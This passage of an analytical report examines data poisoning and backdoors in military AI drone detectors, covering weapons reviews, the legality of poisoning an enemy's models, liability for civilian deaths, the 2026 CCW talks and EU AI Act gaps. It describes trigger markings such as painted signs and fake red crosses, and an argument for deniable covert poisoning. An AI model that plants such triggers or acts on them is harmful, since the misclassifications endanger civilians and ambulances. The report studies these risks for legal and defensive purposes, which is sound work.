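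The largest remaining uncertainty is the public pre-trained model, whose training images nobody can see. A scanner finds no backdoor in the weights, but scanners miss some backdoors. Buchan would make the technical experts responsible for satisfying the reviewer that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. The mathematical work of Goldwasser and colleagues suggests that no supplier could prove this about a system that uses a model from an untrusted source, so the reviewer has to decide how much doubt is acceptable for each way of using the drone. A written statement that the tests found no backdoor but can't rule one out would be more useful to commanders than the word "passed".

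Buchan suggests that a reviewer who still has doubts can restrict a system to defensive use, to stable and predictable surroundings, or to use under direct human control.

| Proposed use | What protects civilians if the detector is wrong | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot chooses the target and steers the drone on live video, and the detector only draws boxes on the screen | The pilot's own view of the vehicle | Approval |
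| The drone attacks by itself for one hour inside a small area of the front | Limits on place and time, and reconnaissance that has just found no civilians there | Approval with conditions |
| The drone searches by itself along a road that civilians use | Nothing | Refusal |

Other reviewers might refuse the second proposal because a civilian could enter the area after the reconnaissance. Some might allow the third if a separate sensor could reliably rule out lorries. The reviewer answered differently in the three cases mainly because each proposal leaves a different amount of protection when the detector's label is false.

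Conditions help only if the drone or its crew can keep to them. The one-hour limit requires software that ends the attack on time, and the area limit requires navigation that works under jamming. If the supplier can't provide these, the second proposal also leads to refusal. Buchan reaches the same conclusion when a condition is technically impossible or proves inadequate.

The air force will probably object that the approved use needs a video link, since it wanted these drones because they can fly without one. Requiring the link is a real military disadvantage. The reviewer can offer to reconsider the third proposal if the supplier replaces the pre-trained model with one whose training data the state can check, but that may take months.

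### Secrets and skills

States usually keep their weapons reviews secret. Buchan notes that this secrecy leads to uneven standards and makes outsiders doubt whether states conduct the reviews properly, or at all. Goussac and Liivoja propose that states share how and when they review weapons, and against which standards, without revealing the results. Experts from several states have begun to do this at a series of meetings. Security was one of eight themes at the 2024 meeting in Sydney. The report of a later meeting in Geneva, *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), summarises national presentations.

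This compromise suits poisoning quite well. A state that published its test results might tell an enemy which markings confuse its drones, but a state would reveal very little by announcing that it requires records of where its data came from and has an independent team attack every model. Outsiders still couldn't check whether it did these things, and a state's finding that its own weapon is lawful doesn't bind anyone else, according to an article on the ICRC's blog (2019).

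Secrecy between the supplier and the reviewer does more direct harm. Goussac and Liivoja write that industry holds much of the information a review needs, and that trade secrets, fear of liability and classification can keep it from the state. A government has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract, so that is when it should demand access to the training records, the list of changes and a copy of the model for testing.

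Britain has access to Avengers, but British companies can't download the Ukrainian footage, so a British reviewer may not be able to look at the images used to train a British drone. Britain can't simply adopt Ukraine's conclusion that a weapon is lawful. It could presumably rely on Ukraine's factual evidence about how the images were labelled, but only if someone in Britain can judge that evidence.

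Reviewers don't have to be engineers, but Buchan asks for a "good grasp" of the technology, enough to understand how the developer trained the system and what the tests showed. For poisoning, a lawyer could learn to ask whether the test images came from the same collection as the training images, who chose the pre-trained model, and whether anyone tested the detector on marked objects. Recognising a poor answer is harder, so the reviewer also needs an engineer who doesn't work for the supplier.

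Such engineers are rarely available near the front. Article 36 doesn't require a standing committee, and a commander with a legal adviser can conduct a review. Vestner and Borgesano describe how Germany reviews cyber tools while planning operations, and think this could be a model for AI. Such reviews would be fast enough for monthly updates. But Buchan doubts that commanders and their advisers have the technical knowledge to review complex AI, and an adviser who receives a new detector the evening before an attack can check little more than whether the file carries the right signature.

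## Is it lawful to poison an enemy's drone, and who answers for the harm?

No treaty specifically bans poisoning the data or models used by an enemy's drones, but during a war the general rules on attacks, deception and the protection of civilians apply. Poisoning that only hides tanks from a drone may be as lawful as a camouflage net, while poisoning meant to make the drone kill civilians is a crime. Lawyers disagree about many cases in between, mainly because the harm comes later and through a weapon that the other side launched.

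### Conti's case for covert poisoning

Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues in *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Articles of War, June 2025) that the United States should secretly poison the military AI of rivals such as China and Russia. The views are his own, not the army's. He would treat poisoning as covert action under Title 50 of the US Code, which requires a formal finding by the president and notice to Congress. In one of his examples, an enemy drone misidentifies American vehicles.

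Conti thinks this work could begin in peacetime. The law of armed conflict would not yet bind the planners, but he would have them follow three of its principles anyway:

- Distinction: they should corrupt only systems with a military purpose, such as a model that identifies military vehicles, and avoid those that support civilian infrastructure.
- Proportionality: they should design triggers to work only in clearly defined military situations, because a misidentification could lead to physical destruction.
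- Necessity: the operation should bring a concrete military advantage, such as making the enemy lose confidence in its own software.

He replaces the claim that corrupted data will "ensure misidentification" with the weaker claim that it may make misidentification more likely. He also accepts that an enemy might keep using a damaged system if it still destroys things, and might blame the United States for any civilian deaths.

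His principles conflict with some of his aims. He wants to prevent misfires that cause unintended destruction, but he also lists misfires among the benefits of poisoning, and the poisoner usually can't choose where they happen. He also applies the principle of distinction incompletely, because even if a targeting model may be a legitimate military target, the drone it guides can still hit a civilian.

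In TNO's experiments on military vehicles, the poisoned models misidentified many vehicles even without the trigger. Conti's advice on triggers assumes that a backdoor does nothing until the trigger appears, so a planner could follow it and still make the enemy's drones more dangerous to everyone.

### Poisoning before a war

Presidential approval would give an operation a basis in American law, but would not make it lawful under international law. In Articles of War's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, two American law professors, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, consider whether poisoning the data China uses to develop AI would violate international law. They conclude that it would probably not be a use of force, which the UN Charter generally prohibits, but could be unlawful intervention if it coerced China in matters that each state may decide for itself. They say they aren't advocating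 such operations.

Corn and Jensen's conclusion may not extend to a backdoor designed to make armed drones fire on their own crews, because its purpose would be physical violence. They accept that cyber sabotage can sometimes be a use of force, and note that many people see Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, as an example.

Samuel White of the National University of Singapore sees a gap in the law. In Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026), he describes poisoning as mainly a peacetime activity, and points out that the law of armed conflict doesn't apply to it retroactively if it causes harm in a later war. He suggests turning to the Martens Clause, a treaty provision under which principles of humanity protect people in cases that no treaty covers, but the orthodox view is that the clause applies only in armed conflict. White concedes that it wouldn't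 supply detailed rules, and it is more a reason for restraint than a rule a court could enforce.

The gap is narrower for backdoors than for crude poisoning, because a backdoor has to be triggered after it is planted and crude poisoning needs no second step. A crew that paints a trigger on its tanks during a war is acting under the law of armed conflict, even if an intelligence service planted the backdoor years before.

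### When is corrupting data an attack?

Computer scientists call any deliberate corruption of a model an attack, but the legal term is narrower. Article 49 of Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Only an attacker in this legal sense must judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, though other military operations still require constant care to spare civilians.

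Changing a label isn't violent in itself, and neither is sending computer code. Many states and experts therefore judge cyber operations by the violence that can be expected to follow. Jonathan Kwik, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, applies a similar test to the deception of military AI in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (2024). In his view, whether poisoning counts as an attack depends on what the poisoner wants and can foresee.

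| What the poisoner wants the drone to do | Is the poisoning an attack, in Kwik's view? |
|---|---|
| Strike its own side | Yes |
| Strike civilians | Yes, and an unlawful one |
| Waste its munitions on anything else | Yes, if the poisoner could reasonably foresee the harm |
| Overlook the poisoner's forces | Probably not, though some lawyers might say yes if the military effect is serious enough |
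| Become generally unreliable | Yes, if the poisoner could reasonably foresee the harm |

Kwik illustrates an attack on civilians with a fictional story in Articles of War's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024). An army hands out toy turtles with a pattern that makes enemy sentry guns misidentify them as rifles, and the guns kill dozens of villagers. This is an evasion attack, not poisoning, but Kwik would judge both the same way. Handing out the turtles was itself an attack, carried out through the enemy's guns.

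White writes that a wartime operation can be an attack even if the harm is delayed or indirect. But delay makes harm harder to foresee. Kwik imagines someone who poisons a weapon to make it more aggressive a month before the enemy plans to use it. That person doesn't know where the weapon will go or who will be nearby, so they can't sensibly weigh the civilian harm. A backdoor gives the poisoner more control over when and where the error occurs, so Kwik thinks backdoors are the most likely to count as attacks.

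He goes further than the Oslo Manual of 2020, a non-binding expert statement of the law. Under the Manual, hackers take on an attacker's duties if they choose what a weapon will hit, or if they intend it to hit civilians or strike indiscriminately. Hackers who foresee indiscriminate strikes without intending them may breach the duty of constant care, but the weapon's user remains the attacker.

William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, also distinguishes control from interference. In *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (Articles of War, 2026), he writes that a state that takes complete control of a missile and uses it against its owner has probably become the attacker, while a state that only deflects the missile, without choosing a new target, probably hasn't. He calls these thoughts preliminary and expects many difficult cases in between.

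Kwik goes further because the user of a poisoned drone often cannot notice the danger. If only the user has an attacker's duties, the poisoner, the only party that knows about the danger, need not weigh the harm. This argument is persuasive when the poisoner has tested a corrupted model and knows how it errs. Under a test based on foresight, however, a state could benefit from not finding out where enemy drones fly. Kwik partly removes that advantage by asking what the poisoner could reasonably foresee, but a court would still need evidence from secret plans.

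### Ruses, perfidy and the red cross

Armies may deceive each other. Article 37 of the Protocol gives camouflage, decoys and misinformation as examples of lawful ruses. It also prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means falsely claiming legal protection in order to betray the enemy's trust. Pretending to surrender and then shooting is a standard example.

A backdoor that makes a detector miss a tank resembles camouflage. One that makes it label the tank "ambulance" is harder to classify. Kwik prefers the view that only a human can be the victim of perfidy, because a machine merely carries out its programming. He accepts that others may treat the software as an extension of its user's will. If an operator sees the label and cancels the strike, the trick has deceived a person, and the argument that it is perfidy is stronger.

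Someone who wears a deceptive pattern may not know whether the enemy's software classifies it as "civilian", "Red Cross" or nothing at all, so it may be hard to prove that they intended to claim protection. A poisoner can rarely make this excuse, because they usually choose the false label themselves.

Whether the ban in Article 37 covers the trick also depends on the consequences. It does not apply if the tank only escapes and nobody dies, but it may apply if the tank's crew uses the trick to kill the drone's operators.

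The law is clearer when the trigger imitates a red cross. Article 38 forbids improper use of the emblem whether or not anyone dies, and painting it on a tank is improper however the detector classifies the tank. Such a trigger would also endanger real ambulances. If the drone's software counts civilians near a target before it attacks, a detector that has learned to ignore anything with a red cross might leave ambulances out of the count. Soldiers who discovered the trick would have less reason to trust the emblem.

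Another backdoor might make a drone report civilians who aren't there, so that it calls off a strike on an arms depot. Although this resembles the illegal use of human shields, Kwik's first instinct is that it doesn't count as that, because no real civilian is in danger. He compares it to spreading a rumour that people live next to the depot, but thinks lawyers could reasonably argue either way.

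### How a hidden tank can endanger a lorry

Kwik sees little additional risk to civilians when an army only hides its own forces. That is true if the drone finds no target and aborts its attack, but a drone with a ranked list of targets may attack something else.

Suppose a drone searches a road with one enemy tank and 40 civilian lorries, and its rule puts tanks before military lorries. The detector has a 0.5 per cent chance of mistaking any civilian lorry for a military one. Normally the drone attacks the tank. If a backdoor hides the tank, the chance that the drone mistakes at least one lorry for a target is

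1 − 0.995⁴⁰ ≈ 18 per cent

if the errors are independent. The backdoor hasn't changed how the detector treats lorries. It has removed the target that would have drawn the strike. A camouflage net could have the same result.

Corrupted data may also reach systems that the poisoner never meant to affect. White compares poisoning data with contaminating an armoured vehicle's fuel, which has limited consequences for civilians, but datasets often serve both military and civilian users. In a Lawfare essay, Emelia Probasco warns that a military trying only to fool a targeting system may cause economic losses, civilian deaths or escalation.

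These are warnings, not records of harm. The drug-dose study that INSS cites shows that small changes to medical data can misdirect a clinical model, but a fault in a military dataset would first have to pass into a civilian model and still affect its output.

Shared infrastructure can also be an argument for poisoning. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) argues that commercial data centres become more plausible targets when they hold military data and models. Corrupting one military model might do much less damage than bombing a building that civilian services also depend on, provided the corruption does not spread beyond that model.

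Whether poisoning a drone escalates a conflict probably depends on who dies. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* concludes that effects on the ground, such as damage and casualties, matter more than whether a system uses AI. It adds that the speed and opacity of AI leave more room for miscalculation. A poisoned drone that ignores a tank is unlikely to widen a war, but one that crosses a border and kills people in a neutral country might. Boothby asks which state would have broken the ban on the use of force if a deflected missile did this, and leaves the question open.

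### Who answers for a fictional strike?

Suppose two fictional parties to the Protocol, Arden and Borland, have been at war for a year. Arden corrupts training images that a Borland contractor buys, so that Borland's detector overlooks vehicles with a certain sign. Arden then paints the sign on its tanks. A Borland commander sends an autonomous drone to search a road that civilians also use. The drone flies over a marked tank, labels a civilian lorry as military and kills the four people inside.

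If Arden poisoned Borland's drones to make them hit civilians, it attacked civilians, and the officers who planned this may have committed a war crime. If it wanted only to protect its tanks, its legal position is much better. If a crew hid a tank under a net and a drone hit a lorry instead, nobody would blame the crew.

That comparison weakens if Arden knew that the drones would go on to search for targets among civilian traffic. Kwik doesn't normally treat hiding as an attack, but his reasoning about foreseeable harm could apply in that case. At a minimum, Arden had to take constant care, for instance by keeping its marked tanks off busy roads. Its position is worse if the corruption also made the detector misread lorries, which a net can't do. Engineers who had tested a poisoned copy would probably have known this.

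Borland launched the drone, and under Article 51(8) of the Protocol, an enemy's violation doesn't release a state from its own duties towards civilians. Borland may argue that it couldn't have found the backdoor, and Kwik would hold a drone's user responsible only for dangers the user could foresee and identify. He distinguishes a state that recklessly approves a model built on unsafe data from one that takes every reasonable precaution and still misses a sophisticated backdoor.

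Borland still has a problem even if it was careful. Davit Khachatryan argues that the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants already applies when a weapon is designed. If Borland's weapons review had found that the detector mistakes 5 in 1,000 civilian lorries for military ones, letting the drone search a busy road alone was dangerous regardless of Arden's interference. The backdoor caused the drone to pass the tank, but Borland decided to let it choose among lorries.

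The commander's criminal liability depends on personal knowledge. Under Article 85, an indiscriminate attack is a grave breach only if the person launches it wilfully, knowing it will cause excessive civilian loss. A commander who had a favourable review, checked that the road was quiet and limited the search to a few minutes has probably committed no crime. Kwik thinks commanders may rely on the review but must watch for signs that a weapon is compromised. If two earlier drones had flown past tanks and hit lorries, a commander who launched a third would have a much weaker defence.

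The developer is a company, and the law of armed conflict applies mainly to states, armed groups and individuals. But what the company disclosed affects how responsible everyone else is. If it told Borland that it didn't know who had labelled the images, Borland accepted that risk. If an engineer found false labels and concealed them, the reviewer and the commander lost their best chance to prevent the deaths, and the engineer bears more responsibility. If an engineer corrupted the labels on Arden's instructions, Arden is responsible for that act because the engineer was acting on its behalf.

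More than one of them can be responsible, because Arden's fault doesn't cancel Borland's. It is less clear whether a criminal court should treat the person who fired the weapon or the person who interfered with it as the perpetrator. Boothby raises this question but says only that the answer may depend on the kind of interference.

### Proving the cause

Investigators would first need to find out why the drone hit the lorry. They could run its recorded video through the poisoned model and through a copy retrained without the corrupted images. If only the retrained copy detects the tank, the backdoor probably hid it.

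It is harder to explain why the detector misread the lorry, because a sound detector sometimes makes the same mistake. Suppose the retrained copy misreads 5 in 1,000 similar lorries and the poisoned model misreads 20. If the corruption only added errors, its share of them is

(20 − 5) ÷ 20 = 75 per cent

This might be enough for a commission that awards compensation, but a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. It also wouldn't prove that Arden had corrupted the images. A one-way drone without a radio link may leave neither video to test nor flight data for the FIRA method.

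It may be impossible to establish even whether a strike used AI. *‘We want to use it for everything’*, an investigation by The Independent and the monitoring group Airwars that appears in Newswav, examined American airstrikes in Iraq in February 2024 that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior US official had boasted that AI helped to pick the targets, but Central Command, which oversees US forces in the region, later said it "did not know" if the strikes had relied on AI. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) reports that the US defence department called this impossible to determine. A military that can't tell whether it used AI in a strike has little hope of showing that someone had poisoned the AI.

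Both governments would also have reasons to mislead investigators. Borland could blame Arden for an ordinary error, or even a deliberate attack, that was Borland's own. *Speed, Scale and Disregard* (McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard, 2026), published by the Norwegian Refugee Council, describes drone strikes without rigorous checks and many deliberate attacks on civilians. Investigators should therefore be wary of claims of poisoning without evidence.

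Arden would want to keep its operation secret. Conti counts deniability as an advantage and recommends preparing information operations to shape how the world sees any civilian harm. He also calls for ethical oversight, but the victims' families would have no way to find out whether it had worked. If nobody can prove the cause, Borland will probably face their claims alone, because it can't easily deny that the drone was its own.

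## Do international and civilian rules cover poisoned military AI?

International rules cover poisoned military AI only through general duties. The European Union's main law on AI names data poisoning but exempts purely military systems. In 2026 states agreed on a more detailed text about autonomous weapons, after removing several of the words most relevant to poisoning.

The international talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts spent three years working on "elements of an instrument", a list of possible rules that may or may not become binding. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

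### What the experts agreed in September

The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, described the report to a preparatory meeting the following week. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is a machine-made transcript of that meeting. By his account, the report affirms that the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons, requires control and human judgement, and lists measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life. These measures are based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and its likely effects in different circumstances. He did not mention poisoning or any duty to protect data and models from interference.

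In its 2019 guiding principles, the group had already asked states that develop or acquire such weapons to consider cybersecurity against hacking and data spoofing. Spoofing usually means feeding false signals to a system in use, so the request doesn't clearly cover training data.

The group's *Rolling text* (2025) of 18 December, an earlier draft, shows how general duties could apply to poisoning. The wording changed before adoption, and most of these provisions were recommendations ("should") rather than duties.

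| Provision in the December draft | How it could reach poisoning | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review of new weapons | Reviewers can ask who supplied the data and the model | It doesn't require them to ask |
| New review after changes that significantly affect how the weapon identifies or selects targets | A poisoned update has such an effect | Nobody orders a review of a change that nobody has noticed |
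| Testing, including realistic simulations | Testers can include marked objects | Tests without the trigger prove little |
| Measures against "unintended bias, including bias in data sets" | A search for skewed data may turn up false labels | A saboteur's false labels are intended |
| No significant change to mission parameters without a human, including through real-time machine learning | It restricts some online learning | A detector can learn a false association while its orders stay the same |
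| Internal investigation and reporting of possible violations | Investigators may find a backdoor after a strike | Other users of the same model may never hear of it |

A later draft, from July 2026, was stricter. According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and called for tests in realistic and variable environments. The ICRC urged states to keep these requirements.

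Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version of the text contains no references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, or design and development. It says Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but Austria's delegate also complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

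Two of the cuts matter particularly for poisoning, because most poisoning happens during development and a precise recall depends on traceability. States keep their existing duties under Article 36 or their own policies, but the cuts leave them less common ground for deciding what those duties require.

States also dropped the December draft's paragraph on making, acquiring and transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. That paragraph might have stopped a state from selling drones after finding a dangerous backdoor in them. In den Bosch explained on 3 September that some delegations rejected the word "shall", while "should" risked weakening existing law. The explanation is in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another machine-made transcript.

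The text still included legal review a few hours before adoption. Türkiye, which isn't a party to Additional Protocol I, said then that each state would conduct reviews according to its own obligations, another United Nations transcript shows. So the text may not give states outside the Protocol any new duty to review their weapons.

The report's definition also leaves out many drones with trained detectors. In den Bosch said that whether the definition covers a weapon depends on what the weapon can do, not what it was designed to do. It covers a weapon that chooses its own targets when people have specified only a category, such as tanks, but apparently not one for which people have picked the particular target or group of targets. The drone that the Ukrainian pilot Mex locked onto a tank would therefore probably fall outside the definition.

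### Two more years of talks

The treaty's Review Conference met from 16 November 2026 until the early hours of 21 November. The experts received a new mandate to develop an instrument in 2027 and 2028, according to Anews, a Turkish news outlet. In 2028 they are to recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The conference didn't start negotiations on a binding treaty. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

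The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 states that wanted binding rules, while LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on The Guardian, gives over 100. Ukraine relies on AI-guided drones, but the report says it supported a protocol or was willing to accept one. In October, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly committee's call to negotiate an instrument. That aim is vaguer, so the vote doesn't show that all 163 want binding rules.

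The United States and Russia argue that existing law is enough, according to a Reuters report carried by bdnews24 (2026). In September, Russia's delegate said that he saw no convincing case for further restrictions and that each state should decide for itself how humans control these weapons. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that several formal meetings at the conference were cancelled because of Russia's procedural objections.

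The argument that existing law suffices is partly right for poisoning. Article 36 already requires parties to review new weapons, and a new treaty would not make backdoors easier to find. But existing law doesn't specify what evidence about data or models is enough for a review, and few states are known to conduct reviews.

The Red Cross wants a binding treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest. One restriction would allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, because these stay military objectives, while a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be civilian again by the afternoon. This would reduce ordinary mistakes, but it gives little protection against a backdoor that makes a detector label a lorry as a tank, because the drone would still hit the lorry even though its target list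 complied with the treaty.

The Geneva talks work by consensus, so a single state can block a treaty there. Stop Killer Robots has suggested moving to the General Assembly, where a majority could start negotiations. A treaty made that way would bind only the states that joined it, and some of the largest makers of military AI might stay out.

### One vision model, two sets of rules

The EU AI Act of 2024 addresses poisoning much more explicitly. Once its rules for high-risk systems take effect, Article 15 will require these systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, providers will have to take measures to prevent, detect and respond to manipulation of training data ("data poisoning") and of pre-trained components ("model poisoning"). But Article 2 excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Swedish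 ALMA drone would therefore be exempt as a weapon, even though it comes from an EU country.

Suppose a European company trains a vision model that finds people and vehicles in aerial images. Border police buy it to detect people crossing a frontier, which the Act lists as a high-risk use. An army buys the same product for its drones. According to the Act's introductory recitals, a system sold for both military and civilian purposes is still covered by the Act, so the company has to guard against poisoning. The army's own use is exempt, but the army benefits from the company's precautions.

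The army's contractor then fine-tunes the model on images of tanks and lorries and sells the result only to armed forces. This new system is exempt, so the Act doesn't require anyone to check the added images or test whether a marking makes the model misclassify a lorry as a tank. The border police's tests wouldn't reveal such a fault, because their version has no tank class.

The company could also sell a separate military edition from the start, which would be exempt even if the company had trained both on the same images. If the company later found that some of those images were poisoned, the Act could require it to correct the border edition but not the military one.

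A defence ministry can close much of this gap through its contracts. Procurement is the stage at which states carry out legal reviews and other checks, according to a description of a SIPRI event published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. A ministry could demand the same evidence that border police would receive, and also demand it for the images its contractor adds.

### What could outsiders check?

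Any international rule about poisoning would conflict with military secrecy. In its September statement, Türkiye also said that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source code or training data. But a state usually wants its own weapons to be free of backdoors, so inspectors would look mainly for haste and carelessness, and less for deliberate cheating. An exporter may be an exception, because it could want a hidden way to stop a buyer from using the drones against it.

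Sharing review methods reveals the least. The December draft encouraged states to do this voluntarily, with allowances for national security and trade secrets, but it wouldn't let other states confirm that reviewers had applied those methods to a particular drone.

Records of data origin would give inspectors something more definite to examine, but the proposals so far are general. One was the deleted reference to traceability. Another, *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* by the campaign group Article 36 (named after the provision), calls for rules that require traceability, as well as openness about targeting functions and the harm they cause. Neither proposal sets out a minimum record, which could include each image's source, its annotator and any later changes.

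A state could prove that it had kept such records without publishing them. It would compute a hash of each record, adding a secret random number so that nobody could guess the contents. It would then combine the hashes in pairs, hash each pair, and repeat until one hash remained, which it would deposit with a neutral body. From then on it couldn't alter a record without detection. For a collection of 5 million images, the number of rounds is

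log₂(5,000,000) ≈ 22.3, rounded up to 23

so the state could prove that one record belonged to the collection by showing that record, its random number and 23 hashes. If 1 per cent of the records were missing or incomplete, an inspector who asked for 300 at random would find at least one with probability

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

The inspector would see 300 records and none of the model's weights. But the check wouldn't show that the labels were right, or that the drones carried a model trained on those images.

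Incident reporting is harder to verify, because when no incidents are reported, outsiders can't tell whether any occurred. The draft provision on incidents required only internal reporting. A shared system could warn everyone who uses a corrupted pre-trained model by giving the file's hash, which identifies the model without revealing how it works. A public warning could also help an enemy, so confidential reports among allies are a more realistic first step.

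*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) proposes shared technical standards that a voluntary consortium of states would keep revising. These would apply when a weapon system needs machine learning to function and the learned part contributes to decisions about lethal force, with or without human oversight. This scope is broader than the Geneva definition because it would cover Mex's drone as well as software that only suggests targets. The paper also points out that the US directive on autonomy in weapons doesn't define which model updates are "substantial" enough to need new checks, a gap that matters when detectors change every month.

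The standards proposed by Simmons-Edler and colleagues would include performance benchmarks, limits on how much performance may decline in unfamiliar surroundings, and records of known failures. These would help with ordinary error, such as a model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. They would be weaker against poisoning, because they put real-world performance ahead of the ability to explain a model, and a backdoored model can perform well. The proposal doesn't include a specific test for backdoors.

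They argue, plausibly, that states can set such standards without disclosing sensitive details. Proving that a weapon meets them is harder. Each government's own staff would test its systems, so the consortium would mostly be checking reports. Outside inspectors could instead submit images to a sealed computer and see only the labels it returned, which would keep the model's weights secret. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this kind of test cannot detect some backdoors. Inspectors would need to see more of the model to look for tampering properly, and few states would allow that.

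A binding treaty would face the same obstacle if it only banned poisoned models. It could be more effective if it limited where and for how long any autonomous weapon may attack. The December draft recommended limits on the duration, area and number of attacks, but left the figures to each state. If a treaty instead banned autonomous searches for targets in towns, for example, investigators could sometimes detect a violation from wreckage, video and the location of the strike. They would still have to show that the drone had chosen its own target, which a state could deny. But the ban would protect people in towns whether a detector's error came from poisoning, poor light or badly chosen training data.
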